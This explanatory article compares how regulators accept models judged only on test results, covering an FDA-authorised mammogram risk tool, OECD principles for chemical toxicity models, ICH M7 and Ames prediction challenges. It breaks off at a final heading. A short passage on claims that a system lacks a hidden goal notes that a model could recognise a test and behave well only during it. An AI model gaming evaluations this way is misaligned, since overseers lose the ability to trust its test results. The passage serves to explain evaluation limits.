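# Approving AI systems on behavioural tests alone: what evidence regulators should accept

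## What does it mean to approve an AI system on behavioural tests alone?

Approving an AI system on behavioural tests alone means letting people rely on it because it did well in tests, without an explanation of how it produces its results. The question of whether to do this comes up in medicine, transport, chemical safety and, more recently, general-purpose AI models such as chatbots. It is common with AI because most current systems are neural networks, which are very large mathematical functions that developers fit to examples instead of writing out as rules. Developers can usually measure what such a system does, but explaining why it does it is much harder.

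Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston uses one system of this kind, Allix5, which the company Clairity sells as Clairity Breast. The US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medicines and medical devices, authorised the software on 30 May 2025 (FDA, 2025). It takes the four standard X-ray images from a routine mammogram and returns the woman's percentage chance of developing breast cancer, or being diagnosed with it, within five years. Imaging Technology News (2026) reported the first patient's score in February.

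Clairity first had to pass a test on 77,511 past mammograms from 44,112 patients at five sites in Georgia, Texas and California, according to FDA's decision summary, a copy of which the consultancy Innolitics publishes. None of the sites had supplied training data, and medical records showed which women later had a biopsy-proven cancer. The main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the software gives a higher score to a woman who develops cancer within five years than to one who does not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking. Clairity Breast scored 0.70 (95% confidence interval 0.69 to 0.72), above the pass mark of 0.64, which reflected the performance of older risk calculators. Excluding women whose doctors found the cancer by following up the same mammogram lowered the AUC to 0.66, which still passed.

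The predicted percentages also had to match, within set limits, the share of women who developed cancer, and overall they did. But among women without a current cancer, the software overestimated the highest risks. It predicted an average risk of 8.65% for the top tenth, of whom about 5.73% developed the disease. The product therefore carries a caution on any score above 5%.

FDA required Clairity to supply a technical description of the algorithm, test plans fixed in advance, independent test data, results for subgroups of patients and a plan for monitoring performance after sale. It did not require the company to explain individual scores, such as why one image scores 1% and another 6%. Connie Lehman, the radiologist who founded the company, said in SAS's *AI for Early Detection*, a podcast interview, that no human reader could do the software's task: "I cannot see these signals". The lack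 of an explanation is better documented for Mirai, an earlier research model from MIT and Massachusetts General Hospital. The Hospitalist reported that Mirai's creators conceded they did not know exactly how it arrives at a score, and that some clinicians hesitated to use it for that reason. The oncologist Elizabeth Mittendorf called Clairity's tool "very comparable" to the MIT and Massachusetts General model, though not the same, in CancerNetwork's *AI-Driven Risk Assessment is Transforming Breast Cancer Screening* (2026).

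### Behavioural and mechanistic evidence

Behavioural evidence comes from what a system outputs or does under test, without reference to how it works inside. Examples are Clairity's 77,511 scored mammograms, a chatbot's exam marks and a self-driving car's crash record. A chatbot's written explanation of its answer is also behavioural evidence, because it is another output. Mechanistic evidence is about the internal or causal process that produces the behaviour, such as the receptor a drug binds to, or the load on each beam of a bridge and the strength of its steel.

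A neural network usually comes with plenty of behavioural evidence and little mechanistic evidence, and the reason lies in how developers make one. Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, write the calculation inside a network in roughly this form:

O = φ( … φ( φ( X · W₁ ) · W₂ ) … · Wₖ )

X is the input as a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a mammogram. Each W is a table of numbers called weights, φ is a simple fixed function that the network applies at every layer, and O is the output. Training starts from arbitrary weights and gradually adjusts them until the outputs fit the examples. Developers choose the shape of the formula, the examples and the measure of success, but they don't choose what each of a large model's billions of weights stands for.

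Secrecy is therefore not the main obstacle, because a developer can see every weight and still not know which feature of the breast tissue raised a woman's score. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that people specify how models learn, but not what they learn. They call the distance between what models can do and what people understand about how they do it the "interpretability gap". By contrast, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that engineers in aerospace, rail and nuclear power design to a precise specification, so they can argue for the safety of the whole from the known behaviour of its parts. People discover the capabilities of a large AI model only after training, when they test it.

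Some mechanistic evidence does exist. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of the internal workings of neural networks, try to explain models after they are built, as with Mirai. In *AsymMirai* (2024), researchers who suspected that Mirai was comparing the two breasts built a simpler, intelligible model around that idea. Fides Schwartz, a radiologist on the study, told The Hospitalist that subtle differences between left and right breast tissue largely determined Mirai's scores. This explanation is partial, and it came after other researchers had already measured how well Mirai predicts.

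### What an official acceptance decides

"Approval" can mean several different official acts. The strictest is a licence before sale, under which a company may not market a product until an authority has judged it safe and effective enough for its stated purpose. Clairity's authorisation is of this type. FDA granted it through De Novo classification, a route for new devices that have no equivalent already on the market (Pharmacy Times, 2025). The decision also created a new class, software that predicts future breast cancer risk from images, and any later maker in that class must meet the same requirements on testing, labelling and monitoring.

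Qualification means accepting a tool for a stated use. For example, a regulator might qualify a laboratory test, or a program that grades tissue samples in drug trials, and companies can then rely on it for that purpose without justifying it again in each application. The regulator is deciding whether to trust a measurement, not whether to allow a treatment on the market. Aviation authorities also apply the term to software tools that engineers use to build or check flight software.

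In a conformity assessment, the maker or an outside body checks that a product and its paperwork meet legal requirements before sale. These requirements can include testing, risk management and record-keeping. The European Union uses these assessments for medical devices, machinery and toys, and its AI Act extends them to AI systems that the law classes as high-risk. A private organisation designated by a government assesses riskier medical devices, while the makers of many other products do the assessment themselves.

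Self-certification trusts the maker most. The maker declares that the product meets the standard and sells it, and the authority checks later, if at all. American car makers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, and the government can buy cars to test and order recalls. European authorities, by contrast, approve a type of car before it goes on sale. The two systems can use similar crash tests, but they differ in who examines the results and whether that happens before or after the public is exposed to the product.

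All these decisions depend on a context of use, meaning the specific decision, population and setting for which people will rely on a method or system. El Filali and Bedar (2026), in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, note that FDA ties its framework for judging the credibility of AI in regulatory decisions to the context of use. For Clairity Breast, the decision is how to manage a woman's future risk, and the score is one of several considerations. The population is women without known breast cancer who come for a screening mammogram. The setting is a clinic with one of two Hologic mammography systems, where doctors consider the score after the radiologist has finished reading the images. FDA's authorisation does not cover using the score to detect cancer or recommend care.

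A change in any of these can change how much evidence is enough, even when the software stays the same. AuntMinnie's *NCCN updates breast cancer screening guidelines* reports that the American cancer network's 2026 guidelines treat a five-year risk of 1.7% or more from AI analysis of a mammogram as a sign of increased risk, which can lead to extra imaging. A falsely high score then means an unnecessary scan and some worry. Mittendorf, in the CancerNetwork interview, also imagined low-risk women having a mammogram only every two or three years. In that use a falsely low score could delay a cancer diagnosis, so a regulator would want to know much more about errors in low scores.

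### Three kinds of claim

People who cite test results to defend an AI system may be making any of three claims, and the same results support some better than others.

- **Tested-conditions claim:** a claim about how often a system errs under conditions like those of the test. Example: "On Hologic mammograms from American screening centres, the software ranks a woman who will develop cancer above one who will not about 70% of the time."
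- **Extrapolation claim:** a claim that performance will hold under conditions that nobody tested. Example: "The software will do as well on another manufacturer's machines."
- **Absence claim:** a claim that a system lacks some property, such as a hidden aim or a dangerous ability. Example: "This chatbot has no concealed goal of its own."

A tested-conditions claim can be supported by a large enough sample that resembles the cases to come, without a theory of how the system works. Clairity's results for women with breast implants show why sample size matters. The software's AUC for them was 0.73, higher than for the whole group, but only 1,738 of the mammograms showed implants and the confidence interval ran from 0.59 to 0.87. Because that range includes the pass mark of 0.64, FDA treated the software's effectiveness for these women as undemonstrated, and the label carries a warning. More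 testing of the same sort could settle whether the software works for them.

More testing on Hologic machines would not support the claim about another manufacturer's machines. Extrapolating requires a reason, independent of the test score, to think that the new conditions resemble the old in the respects that matter. Stanovsky and colleagues mainly illustrate this with car safety. Because force equals mass times acceleration, a car that protects its passengers in a crash at 50 km/h should also protect them at lower speeds, where the deceleration is smaller. (This is a simplification, since an airbag can injure a badly seated passenger even in a slow crash.) They concede that drug regulators also work with incomplete theories, but object that deep learning offers no causal theory at all to guide the choice of test cases.

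One paper illustrates what can go wrong with an invented example of a talking toy that must refuse dangerous requests. Suppose every dangerous request in the test set contains the word "help" and no safe one does. A model could pass by reacting to that word alone, then give bomb-making instructions to a child whose request doesn't contain it. The example doesn't show how often real systems pass for such reasons, but the paper also cites documented cases, including models that answered "yes" to any question containing the phrase "Do you see a". The latest International AI Safety Report uses the term "evaluation gap" for a similar worry. Computer Weekly quotes the report's warning that benchmark results alone cannot reliably predict real-world utility or risk.

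The FDA handled the problem in Clairity's case mostly by narrowing the permission. The software may analyse images only from the Hologic systems used in the test, and the company must watch for changes in those machines that could affect the scores. Some extrapolation remains. It takes five years to learn whether a woman developed cancer, so the test used images from years before the authorisation. Relying on a score for a patient today means assuming that women and mammograms have not changed much since.

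Claims that a system lacks some property are even harder to support. One bad result can refute such a claim, but a clean record supports it only to the extent that the tests would have revealed the property. If a test never gives a false alarm and would expose the property nine times out of ten when it is present, a clean result cuts the odds that the system has it to a tenth of what they were. If the system would pass whether or not it had the property, the odds don't change, however often the test is repeated. A model that can recognise a test and behave well for its duration comes close to this second case.

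### The dispute

Regulators and researchers disagree about what to do when behavioural evidence is all there is. Some think deployment should wait until developers can explain the system's internals, at least where a failure would be grave. Without an explanation, they argue, nobody can tell whether a system gets answers right for lasting reasons or because of some accident in the test data. Others reply that doctors have long prescribed medicines whose mechanism nobody knew, and that explanations of neural networks are themselves incomplete and sometimes wrong. They also argue that testing a system carefully for a narrow use, monitoring it after release and being able to withdraw it protect the public better than explaining its internals would. Stanovsky and colleagues take a middle position, allowing AI in high-risk work only if a human approves its decisions.

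Two position papers from 2026 start from very different points. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues mainly from absence claims about advanced models, while *The Open-Box Fallacy* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026) argues mainly from specific uses in fields such as health care, credit and employment.

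## How did chemical regulators come to accept models without a known mechanism?

Chemical regulators had to settle much the same question in the early 2000s. Computer models could by then predict some toxic effects from a chemical's structure, but for many of these models nobody could explain how the structure led to the effect. Regulators agreed that such a model could still be useful and listed the information that should come with it. In 2023 they added checks on each prediction.

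A quantitative structure-activity relationship, or QSAR, is a model that predicts a chemical's effect from its structure. Some are very simple. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which coordinates chemical testing rules among its mostly wealthy member countries, printed one for the fathead minnow, a small freshwater fish, in the OECD's *Guidance Document on the Validation of (Quantitative) Structure-Activity Relationship Models* (2007):

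log LC50 = −0.846 × log Kow − 1.39

LC50 is the concentration, in moles per litre, that kills half the fish within 96 hours. Kow measures how much more readily the chemical dissolves in octanol, an oily alcohol, than in water. A chemical with a log Kow of 2 should have an LC50 of about 0.0008, and one with a log Kow of 4 an LC50 of about 0.000017, so the second is roughly fifty times as toxic. Toxicologists know that the equation works because oily molecules build up in the fatty membranes of the fish's cells and disturb them. It applies only to chemicals that do their harm in this way.

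Regulators wanted models without a known mechanism because they had tens of thousands of chemicals to assess, each of which might need many different tests, and they could not run them all. *In Silico Prediction of Chronic Oral Reference Doses for PIANO Target Analytes* (Rockswold, Joseph and colleagues, 2026) describes a current case. Chemists can identify nearly 300 compounds when a jet fuel called JP-5 gets into drinking water, but only 43 of the 290 studied had a published safe daily dose. For the others, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) borrows a dose from a related compound, often the most toxic one in the group. Without a model, regulators may therefore have to rely on a cruder guess, since nobody is going to run the laboratory tests.

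QSAR software comes in two main types. Rule-based systems apply knowledge that experts have written down. For example, Derek for Windows searches a molecule for "structural alerts", fragments that toxicologists associate with a particular kind of harm, and displays any match with its references. A user who disagrees can look up the rule and dispute it. Statistical systems start from a training set of test results for many chemicals. They find correlations between those results and descriptors, which are numbers calculated from each chemical's structure, such as its size or the charge on its atoms. In its *COM guidance statement (G11)* (2026), the UK's Committee on Mutagenicity asks experts to check that a correlation in the training set reflects a cause rather than a coincidence.

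The line between the two types is not sharp. Some of Derek's alerts rest on patterns that toxicologists observed without knowing the reason, and some come with no comment on mechanism. Regulators write "(Q)SAR" to cover both qualitative rules and quantitative equations. The 2007 guidance also covers neural networks, and notes that their structure does not generally correspond to a toxic mechanism in any obvious way.

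### The five principles

Regulators were already using QSARs before they had common rules for judging them, and practice differed between countries and between agencies within a country. In March 2002 two chemical industry associations held a workshop in Setúbal, Portugal, which proposed a first set of principles. An OECD expert group tested the principles on eleven cases, including Derek and models of fish toxicity and cancer, and then reworded the principles. Member countries agreed on the final five principles in November 2004, with explanatory notes (OECD (2004)). The principles list the information a model should come with but set no pass marks, because the OECD left the decision to accept a model to each national authority.

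**A defined endpoint** requires the developer to state exactly which property the model predicts and how laboratories measured it. "Biodegradation", for example, can mean the first small change to a molecule or its complete breakdown into carbon dioxide and other simple products. A model that accurately predicts the first can still mislead a regulator who needs to know about the second.

One principle calls for an unambiguous algorithm, meaning that the description should let somebody else reproduce the prediction. Companies that sell QSAR software do not always publish their methods, and according to the 2004 notes this was likely to hinder acceptance. Assessors can now accept an undisclosed algorithm for some purposes if they can run the software themselves and get the same result. Since the principle requires only that others can repeat the calculation, a neural network with published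 weights could meet it.

A model's **domain of applicability** is the range of inputs within which its predictions have a stated reliability. The OECD guidance illustrates it with a model that predicts the narcotic effect of an alcohol from its molecular weight, using data on ethanol, propanol, butanol, hexanol and heptanol. Pentanol is inside the domain because it belongs to the same family and its weight falls between those of butanol and hexanol. Methanol is lighter than any alcohol in the data and octanol is heavier, so predicting their effects means extrapolating outside the domain.

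Most models use several descriptors, which makes the boundary harder to draw. The simplest method is to record the lowest and highest value of each descriptor in the training set, but this can leave large gaps. If the training chemicals are either small and oily or large and water-soluble, a small water-soluble molecule falls within both ranges although the model has no data on anything like it. Another method is to measure how far a new chemical lies from the centre of the training data. With one descriptor, this distance, or leverage, is

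h = 1/n + (x − x̄)² / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²

where n is the number of training chemicals, x is the new chemical's value, x̄ is the training average and the sum runs over the training chemicals. Modellers usually become suspicious when h exceeds 3p/n, where p is the number of descriptors plus one. For one fish toxicity model with 86 training chemicals and a single descriptor, the warning level was 3 × 2 / 86, or about 0.07. Two of the eight chemicals that the modellers used to test it were above that level.

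A chemical can be dangerous in a way that its descriptor values don't show. Simple esters, a common class of organic compounds, have a mild narcotic effect on aquatic animals. Adding a halogen atom such as chlorine at one particular position makes an ester react with large molecules in the animal's body, which sharply increases its toxicity. Some programs therefore also split each new molecule into fragments and issue a warning if any fragment is missing from the training set. The guidance also describes a more extensive method by Dimitrov and colleagues, which checks in turn a chemical's physical properties, its structural similarity to chemicals that the model predicted correctly, its likely mechanism and its metabolism. Predictions for chemicals that pass all four checks are more reliable, but fewer chemicals pass.

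The jet fuel study's models became unreliable outside their domain. The longest straight-chain hydrocarbon with a published dose in the data was nonane, which has nine carbon atoms. For chains of more than 29 carbons, the equations' predictions differed by several orders of magnitude. In the heaviest group of oils with chains this long, some predicted safe doses were up to a million times lower than the published dose for white mineral oil, which doctors give to children as a laxative. Rockswold and colleagues attribute part of the gap to the body absorbing very little of the oil, but by their figures this explains a factor of only about 100. They advise against using the models for such compounds.

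**Appropriate measures of goodness-of-fit, robustness and predictivity.** Goodness-of-fit is how closely the model reproduces its own training data. The usual measure is R², the share of the variation in the results that the model accounts for. Developers can generally raise R² by adding more descriptors, even useless ones, so it is weak evidence by itself. A robust model changes little when its developers remove some of the chemicals and fit it again. Predictivity is accuracy on new chemicals. Measuring it requires external validation, which means testing the model on data that played no part in building or choosing it.

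In the jet fuel study, R², which measures how well a model fits its data, ranged from 0.44 to 0.50 across five equations. Q², a related score meant to show how well a model predicts, was only 0.06 for one equation, which the researchers dropped. The other four scored between 0.18 and 0.41, which they considered acceptable. Clairity Breast, by contrast, had to meet a pass mark. Under the OECD principles, a toxicity regulator decides whether a Q² of 0.18 is good enough.

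### A mechanism, "if possible"

The fifth principle is "a mechanistic interpretation, if possible", meaning an explanation of why a model's descriptors should be related to the effect it predicts. According to the OECD notes of 2004, the aim was to make sure somebody had looked for a connection and recorded what they found, "not to reject models that have no apparent mechanistic basis".

The 2007 guidance gives a practical reason for the words "if possible". Modellers usually improve a QSAR in rounds, testing ideas about the cause, adding chemicals and replacing descriptors. A useful model may lack an explanation because it is at an early stage, or because nobody has yet gathered the relevant findings from the literature. Some developers start with descriptors that represent a known mechanism, while others pick whichever descriptors fit best and look for an explanation afterwards.

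Explanations found after a model is built can be incomplete. Debnath and colleagues, whose work the guidance uses as an example, fitted an equation to the mutation-causing strength of 88 aromatic amines in *Salmonella* bacteria, and it accounted for about 81% of the variation. They could explain why oilier compounds were stronger, and why compounds that give up electrons easily were stronger, since oxidation turns these amines into their harmful form. They also kept a term for how readily a molecule accepts electrons, although they had no simple explanation for it.

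According to the guidance, a model that needs dozens of descriptors to make one prediction is unlikely to have a mechanistic basis. The best jet fuel equations each have between 25 and 34 descriptors. Rockswold and colleagues say that their approach meets the other four principles but that they cannot link the descriptors to the predicted doses physically, chemically or biologically. They argue that this "does not automatically disqualify our model", and the 2004 notes support them.

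When a model has no known mechanism, the assessor first records that the explanation is missing. Under the current rules, a requirement that the applicant has not met or has not documented counts as highly uncertain unless there is a good justification. The authority then decides how much that uncertainty matters for the purpose at hand. The assessor also looks for evidence about how the chemical acts. Suppose a model predicts that a substance will not cause skin allergies, but chemists know the substance binds to proteins, which is how many such allergies begin. The applicant must then explain why the prediction should stand. Toxicologists can therefore use independent knowledge of chemistry to catch some of an unexplained model's mistakes.

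The 2007 guidance said that regulators would eventually require a mechanistic interpretation as they came to rely on QSARs more. In OECD (2015), the EPA and Health Canada also stressed the importance of considering mechanisms. But new guidance in 2023 left the principle's wording unchanged, including "if possible".

### Checking each prediction

Regulators did change how they assess predictions. Nearly two decades of use had shown them that a valid model could still give an unacceptable answer for a particular chemical. The European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) and Italy's national health institute led a group of more than 40 experts, who wrote the OECD's *(Q)SAR Assessment Framework* (2023). It keeps the five principles for models and adds four for predictions. The input must be correct, the substance must be within the applicability domain, the prediction must be reliable, and the outcome must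 be fit for the regulatory purpose.

The experts divided these principles into 14 elements, and an assessor grades the uncertainty of each one as low, medium or high. The ECHA scientist who helped lead the work, Gissi (2023), in *Assessment of (Q)SAR predictions and results*, gave examples of how the grades apply. This table has one for each principle:

| Principle | Low uncertainty | Medium uncertainty | High uncertainty |
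|---|---|---|---|
| Correct input | The applicant gives the structure and the optional log Kow value | The applicant gives the structure only | The applicant gives only a registry number, which does not clearly identify the structure |
| Within the applicability domain | The software places the chemical fully inside and explains why | The software places it fully inside, but the method is unclear | Some fragments of the chemical are missing from the training data |
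| Reliable prediction (for an amine with eight carbon atoms) | The model predicts similar amines with six to ten carbons well | It predicts similar amines well, but these have only three to six carbons | It gets one of the amines with six to ten carbons wrong |
| Fit for purpose (the law requires a specific fish test) | The model predicts the result of that test | It predicts deaths after 96 hours, but the species is unclear | It predicts "fish acute toxicity", with no details |

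Each element also has a weight of low, medium or high, depending on how critical it is for the decision. The OECD framework includes suggested weights, which an authority can change. The assessor then combines the grades into an overall uncertainty. The highest uncertainty among the high-weight elements largely determines the result, so good grades on other elements cannot make up for serious doubt about a critical one. Doubt about a minor element need not rule out a prediction, but the assessor must give a convincing reason for treating it as minor. The framework suggests accepting predictions with low or medium overall uncertainty.

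A reliable prediction can still be unfit for its purpose. If a rule applies to substances with a water solubility below 0.10 milligrams per litre, and a model predicts 0.09 with a wide margin of error, the assessor cannot tell whether the rule applies. The same prediction might be adequate if the threshold were 10 milligrams per litre.

Applicants often submit predictions from several models, and some rules require it. The international guideline on mutagenic impurities in medicines (ICH M7), for example, requires one rule-based and one statistical model. Agreement between models lowers uncertainty only if they are independent and have different weaknesses. Two models with the same gap in their training data can agree and both be wrong. The second edition of the OECD's *(Q)SAR Assessment Framework*, published in 2024, added a standard form for reporting results that combine several predictions.

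Once an authority has assessed a model, it can reuse that assessment for the next chemical. It has to reassess the model for a new regulatory purpose, because the property the law requires information on, the weight of each element and the uncertainty the authority can tolerate may all differ.

### One chemical, two decisions

Suppose a company develops a new solvent, and a statistical model predicts that it will not cause mutations in bacteria. The company has described the input fully, and the model predicts the result of the right test and is accurate for similar chemicals. But one fragment of the solvent's molecule never occurred in the training data, so the uncertainty about the applicability domain is high on Gissi's scale.

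The gap is especially worrying because the prediction is negative. Many models predict harm by detecting fragments associated with it. If a fragment was absent from the training data, the model has no such association to use, so a result of "no mutations" may only reflect a lack of information.

An agency first uses the prediction to help decide which of several thousand chemicals to test sooner in the laboratory. A mistake here would delay a test, so the agency gives the domain a low weight. All the other elements have low uncertainty, and the assessor explains why the missing fragment matters little for a ranking. The overall uncertainty is low, so the agency accepts the prediction.

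A year later the company submits the same prediction as evidence that the solvent does not need to be classified as a mutagen and carry a hazard label. No laboratory test will follow this time, so a mistake could expose workers and customers to a harmful substance without a warning. The agency therefore gives the domain a high weight. One critical element with high uncertainty makes the whole prediction highly uncertain, so the agency rejects it.

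The agency's leniency in the first decision is justified only if the tests take place. If its budget runs out halfway down the list, the chemicals ranked low go untested, which is much like approving them, and the agency should have judged the predictions more strictly.

The company could still rescue its case for classification by finding reliable test results for other chemicals that contain the fragment and showing that the model predicts them well. It could also ask toxicologists to examine the fragment for any plausible way of reacting with DNA, or to argue from data on similar chemicals, known as read-across. The Committee on Mutagenicity recommends this kind of expert review when software cannot reach a verdict because a chemical is outside the domain. It cites a 2021 study by Jayasekara and colleagues in which experts changed the outcome in 75% of such cases, though that figure does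 not show how often the experts were right.

### What the framework left open

The framework sets no numerical thresholds for accepting a model or a prediction, because scientists had not agreed on any and the right threshold depends on the property and the purpose. It also does not prescribe one way to define the applicability domain, since several valid methods exist. Two careful agencies could therefore reach different conclusions about the same prediction, even if they were answering the same regulatory question.

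A more surprising gap concerns external predictivity, or how well a model performs on chemicals that its developers did not use. The 2004 notes already called for more work on what should count as external validation. Some members of the 2023 group asked for guidance on how to measure external predictivity. The group began discussing this towards the end of the project but left it out, because there was no scientific consensus and settling the matter would have required an extensive literature review. Gissi listed a technical annex on external predictivity among future tasks.

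One of the measures in the 2007 guidance shows why agreement is difficult:

Q²ext = 1 − Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²

Here yᵢ is the measured value for a test chemical, ŷᵢ is the model's prediction and ȳ is the average measured value in the training set. The top of the fraction adds up the model's squared errors. The bottom adds up how far the test chemicals' values are from the training average, so the score depends on which chemicals the developers chose for the test.

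Suppose a model is wrong by 0.5 for every test chemical. If the chemicals' measured values all lie 1.0 from the training average, the score is 1 − 0.25/1.00, or 0.75. If they lie only 0.6 from the average, it is 1 − 0.25/0.36, or about 0.31. The first score is much higher even though the model is equally accurate in both tests. A regulator comparing two models by this measure needs to see the test chemicals as well as the scores.

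## How accurate did toxicity models have to be before they could replace a laboratory test?

Regulators never set a minimum accuracy. In June 2014 the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which medicines regulators and drug companies agree on common rules, adopted its M7 guideline. M7 lets companies use two QSAR models, which predict toxicity from chemical structure, instead of a laboratory test to decide whether an impurity in a medicine can cause mutations. Honma (2025), in *Guidelines for the assessment and control of mutagenic impurities in pharmaceuticals*, calls M7 the first international guideline to endorse QSAR as an alternative to a biological test when assessing risks to human health. Published studies found that the models available at the time had a sensitivity below 50% for new kinds of chemical, meaning they detected fewer than half of those that cause mutations.

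### The rule for drug impurities

A medicine contains traces of the chemicals used to make it and substances that form as it ages. Some of these can damage DNA and so cause cancer. The usual laboratory check is the Ames test. Technicians take bacteria that cannot grow without a certain nutrient, expose them to the chemical, and count the colonies that mutate and grow without the nutrient. They repeat the test with a rat liver extract, because the body can turn a harmless chemical into a harmful one. By a common rule, the result is positive if there are at least twice as many colonies as in an untreated control.

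Companies cannot easily run this test on every impurity. A test that meets regulatory standards costs more than $10,000, according to *AmesNet*, and a company may need predictions for hundreds of impurities. Some impurities are so scarce or unstable that chemists cannot collect enough to test.

The current version of the rule is ICH's *Assessment and Control of DNA Reactive (Mutagenic) Impurities in Pharmaceuticals* (2023), known as M7(R2). A company first looks for existing test data. If there are none, it runs one rule-based and one statistical model, both of which predict the result of an Ames test. If neither model finds a reason for concern, the company may treat the impurity as non-mutagenic without testing it. If either model predicts a positive result, the company must keep the impurity below a strict limit or run the Ames test. A negative result in a properly conducted test overrides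 the models. Experts may review any prediction and overrule it with justification. ICH suggests this review "if warranted", but Honma considers further justification, expert review or a test necessary when the predictions conflict or are inconclusive.

The limit for a mutagen whose cancer risk nobody has measured is 1.5 micrograms a day in a medicine taken for more than ten years, and 120 micrograms a day in treatments of up to a month. ICH associates the lower figure with a theoretical extra lifetime cancer risk of less than 1 in 100,000, compared with an overall lifetime risk of more than 1 in 3. The calculation is deliberately cautious, extrapolating in a straight line down from the dose that gives half the animals tumours, in the most sensitive species and organ. A few families of very potent carcinogens, including the nitrosamines, need lower limits.

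Regulators can tolerate imperfect models mainly because these quantities are so small, which limits the harm from a false negative. But the strict limit applies only to impurities that someone has flagged. If both models wrongly clear a mutagen, the ordinary limits for impurities apply instead. For a drug taken at 100 milligrams a day, ICH's general guideline on drug substances allows an impurity to reach 0.15%, or 150 micrograms a day, before the company has to justify its safety. That is a hundred times the limit for a mutagen, and on the same straight-line assumption the theoretical risk could reach 1 in 1,000. This is a worst case, since most impurities never get that high and most mutagens are less potent than the limit assumes.

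ICH is preparing a third revision, M7(R3). RAPS's *ICH releases guidelines on developing medicines* reports that it will be an addendum on nitrosamines. ICH plans to adopt it in May 2028, according to an October 2024 work plan that a user posted to the forum thread *ICH M7 & Nitrosamines Impurities*.

Vendors update their models about once a year, so a later version could flag an impurity that a model cleared early in a drug's development. Hasselgren, Bercu and colleagues (2020), in *Management of pharmaceutical ICH M7 (Q)SAR predictions*, ran old and new versions of six models on 3,367 chemicals resembling drug impurities. Over four to eight years, fewer than 5% of predictions changed from negative to positive in any model. ICH now advises companies to repeat the predictions before applying to sell the drug. The study measured how stable the predictions were but not how accurate, because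 none of the chemicals had Ames results to check against.

### A blind test on unpublished results

Earlier attempts to measure accuracy had shown that public data could make models look more accurate than they were. Researchers at Roche tested four QSAR tools and found sensitivities of 65% to 85% on published chemicals, but only 17% to 43% on the company's own unpublished ones. Vendors had built their models largely from the published results, so a test on published chemicals partly measured how well the models reproduced data they were built on.

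Japan's National Institute of Health Sciences had access to a better test set. Since 1979, Japanese law has required companies to check new chemicals for mutagenicity before making or importing more than 100 kilograms a year. The results are confidential, except those for the strongest mutagens. The institute started with a list of 20,761 chemicals and removed mixtures, polymers, metals and duplicates, which left 12,140. At least 85% of these had no Ames result in public databases or the QSAR vendors' databases.

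*Improvement of quantitative structure–activity relationship (QSAR) tools for predicting Ames mutagenicity* (Honma, Kitazawa and colleagues, 2018) describes the resulting Ames/QSAR International Challenge. Between 2014 and 2017, 12 vendors from seven countries entered 17 tools. In each of three rounds, the institute sent the vendors about 4,000 chemical structures without the test results and scored their predictions. It then released the test results, which vendors could use to improve their tools before the next round.

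Average sensitivity barely changed across the three rounds (56.7%, 58.0% and 57.1%). Average specificity, the share of true negatives that a test clears, rose from 77.7% to 84.2% and then fell to 79.9%. Honma and colleagues suggest that the third round was harder because it contained more large and unusual molecules. They still conclude that the best tools, which were more than 80% accurate, had almost matched the Ames test itself, because laboratories testing the same chemical agree about 85% of the time.

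The table gives their average third-round results for each type of tool. The last column shows how a "model" that answered "negative" for every chemical would have done.

| Third round | Rule-based (6 tools) | Statistical (10 tools) | Always "negative" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 58.3% | 56.4% | 0% |
| Specificity | 75.5% | 82.5% | 100% |
| Accuracy | 73.1% | 78.9% | 85.7% |
| Balanced accuracy | 66.9% | 69.5% | 50% |
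| Negative predictive value | 91.5% | 92.2% | 85.7% |

Rules written by experts gave no clear advantage. The statistical tools raised fewer false alarms than the rule-based ones and found almost as many mutagens, although their sensitivity ranged from 31.7% to 67.6%. The comparison doesn't cleanly test whether knowing the mechanism helps, because some rule-based tools also rely on patterns that software found in the data.

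### Why always answering "negative" scores so well

Only about 14.5% of the 12,140 chemicals were mutagens. Because of this class imbalance, a model that calls every chemical negative is right about 85.5% of the time but finds no mutagens. Only one of the 16 tools in the table was more accurate than that. It reached 87.3%, but it gave no prediction for 14% of the chemicals. Roughly 87% of those it did answer were negative, so answering "negative" for all of them would have been about as accurate.

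Uesawa (2024), in *Progress in Predicting Ames Test Outcomes from Chemical Structures*, makes the same objection to judging the challenge by accuracy. Honma's 2025 review still cites an average accuracy of about 85% as a sign of progress.

Class imbalance also undermines the comparison with the laboratory. The 85% agreement between laboratories comes from chemicals that the US National Toxicology Program tested. About 35% of the chemicals in its database were mutagens, because it often chose suspicious-looking ones, so always answering "negative" would score only 65% on that mix. Agreeing 85% of the time there is much harder than being right 85% of the time on the Japanese chemicals, so 85% accuracy on the Japanese chemicals does not show that a model performs as well as a second laboratory.

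Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, avoids the problem by giving mutagens and non-mutagens equal weight. A model that always predicts "negative" scores 50%, the same as a coin toss. The tools averaged 67.2%, 71.1% and 68.5% on this measure in the three rounds, which is clearly better than guessing but far from perfect.

A second challenge, run from 2020 to 2022, shows the same conflict between measures. Furuhama, Kitazawa and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of QSAR models for predicting mutagenicity*, report that 21 teams, many from universities, predicted results for 1,589 new chemicals. They had the earlier 12,000 or so chemicals as training data, and several used deep learning (neural networks with many layers). The models that teams had chosen before seeing the answers averaged 46.3% sensitivity and 87.5% specificity, no improvement on the first challenge.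 The five models that the organisers classed purely as deep learning averaged about 40% sensitivity, and the ten statistical models about 43%.

A model from Gifu University had an accuracy of 86.0%, above the 85.1% it would have scored by labelling every chemical "negative", but it missed about three-quarters of the mutagens. A model from the company MN-AM, which combined expert rules with deep learning, had a lower accuracy of 79.5% but found 76.9% of the mutagens among the chemicals for which it gave a prediction. Choosing by accuracy would favour the Gifu model, although a regulator worried about cancer would prefer MN-AM's.

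Some models also gave no prediction for many chemicals, usually because these lay outside their applicability domain. Uesawa compared all 109 models from the two challenges and found that those covering fewer chemicals tended to score better. After adjusting for this, he estimated the best balanced accuracy at 76.9%, though the adjustment is a statistical estimate and not a new test. The top four models in his overall ranking came from his own university. A regulator comparing two scores therefore needs to know how many chemicals each model left out, since someone still has to decide how to handle them.

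### What a negative prediction is worth

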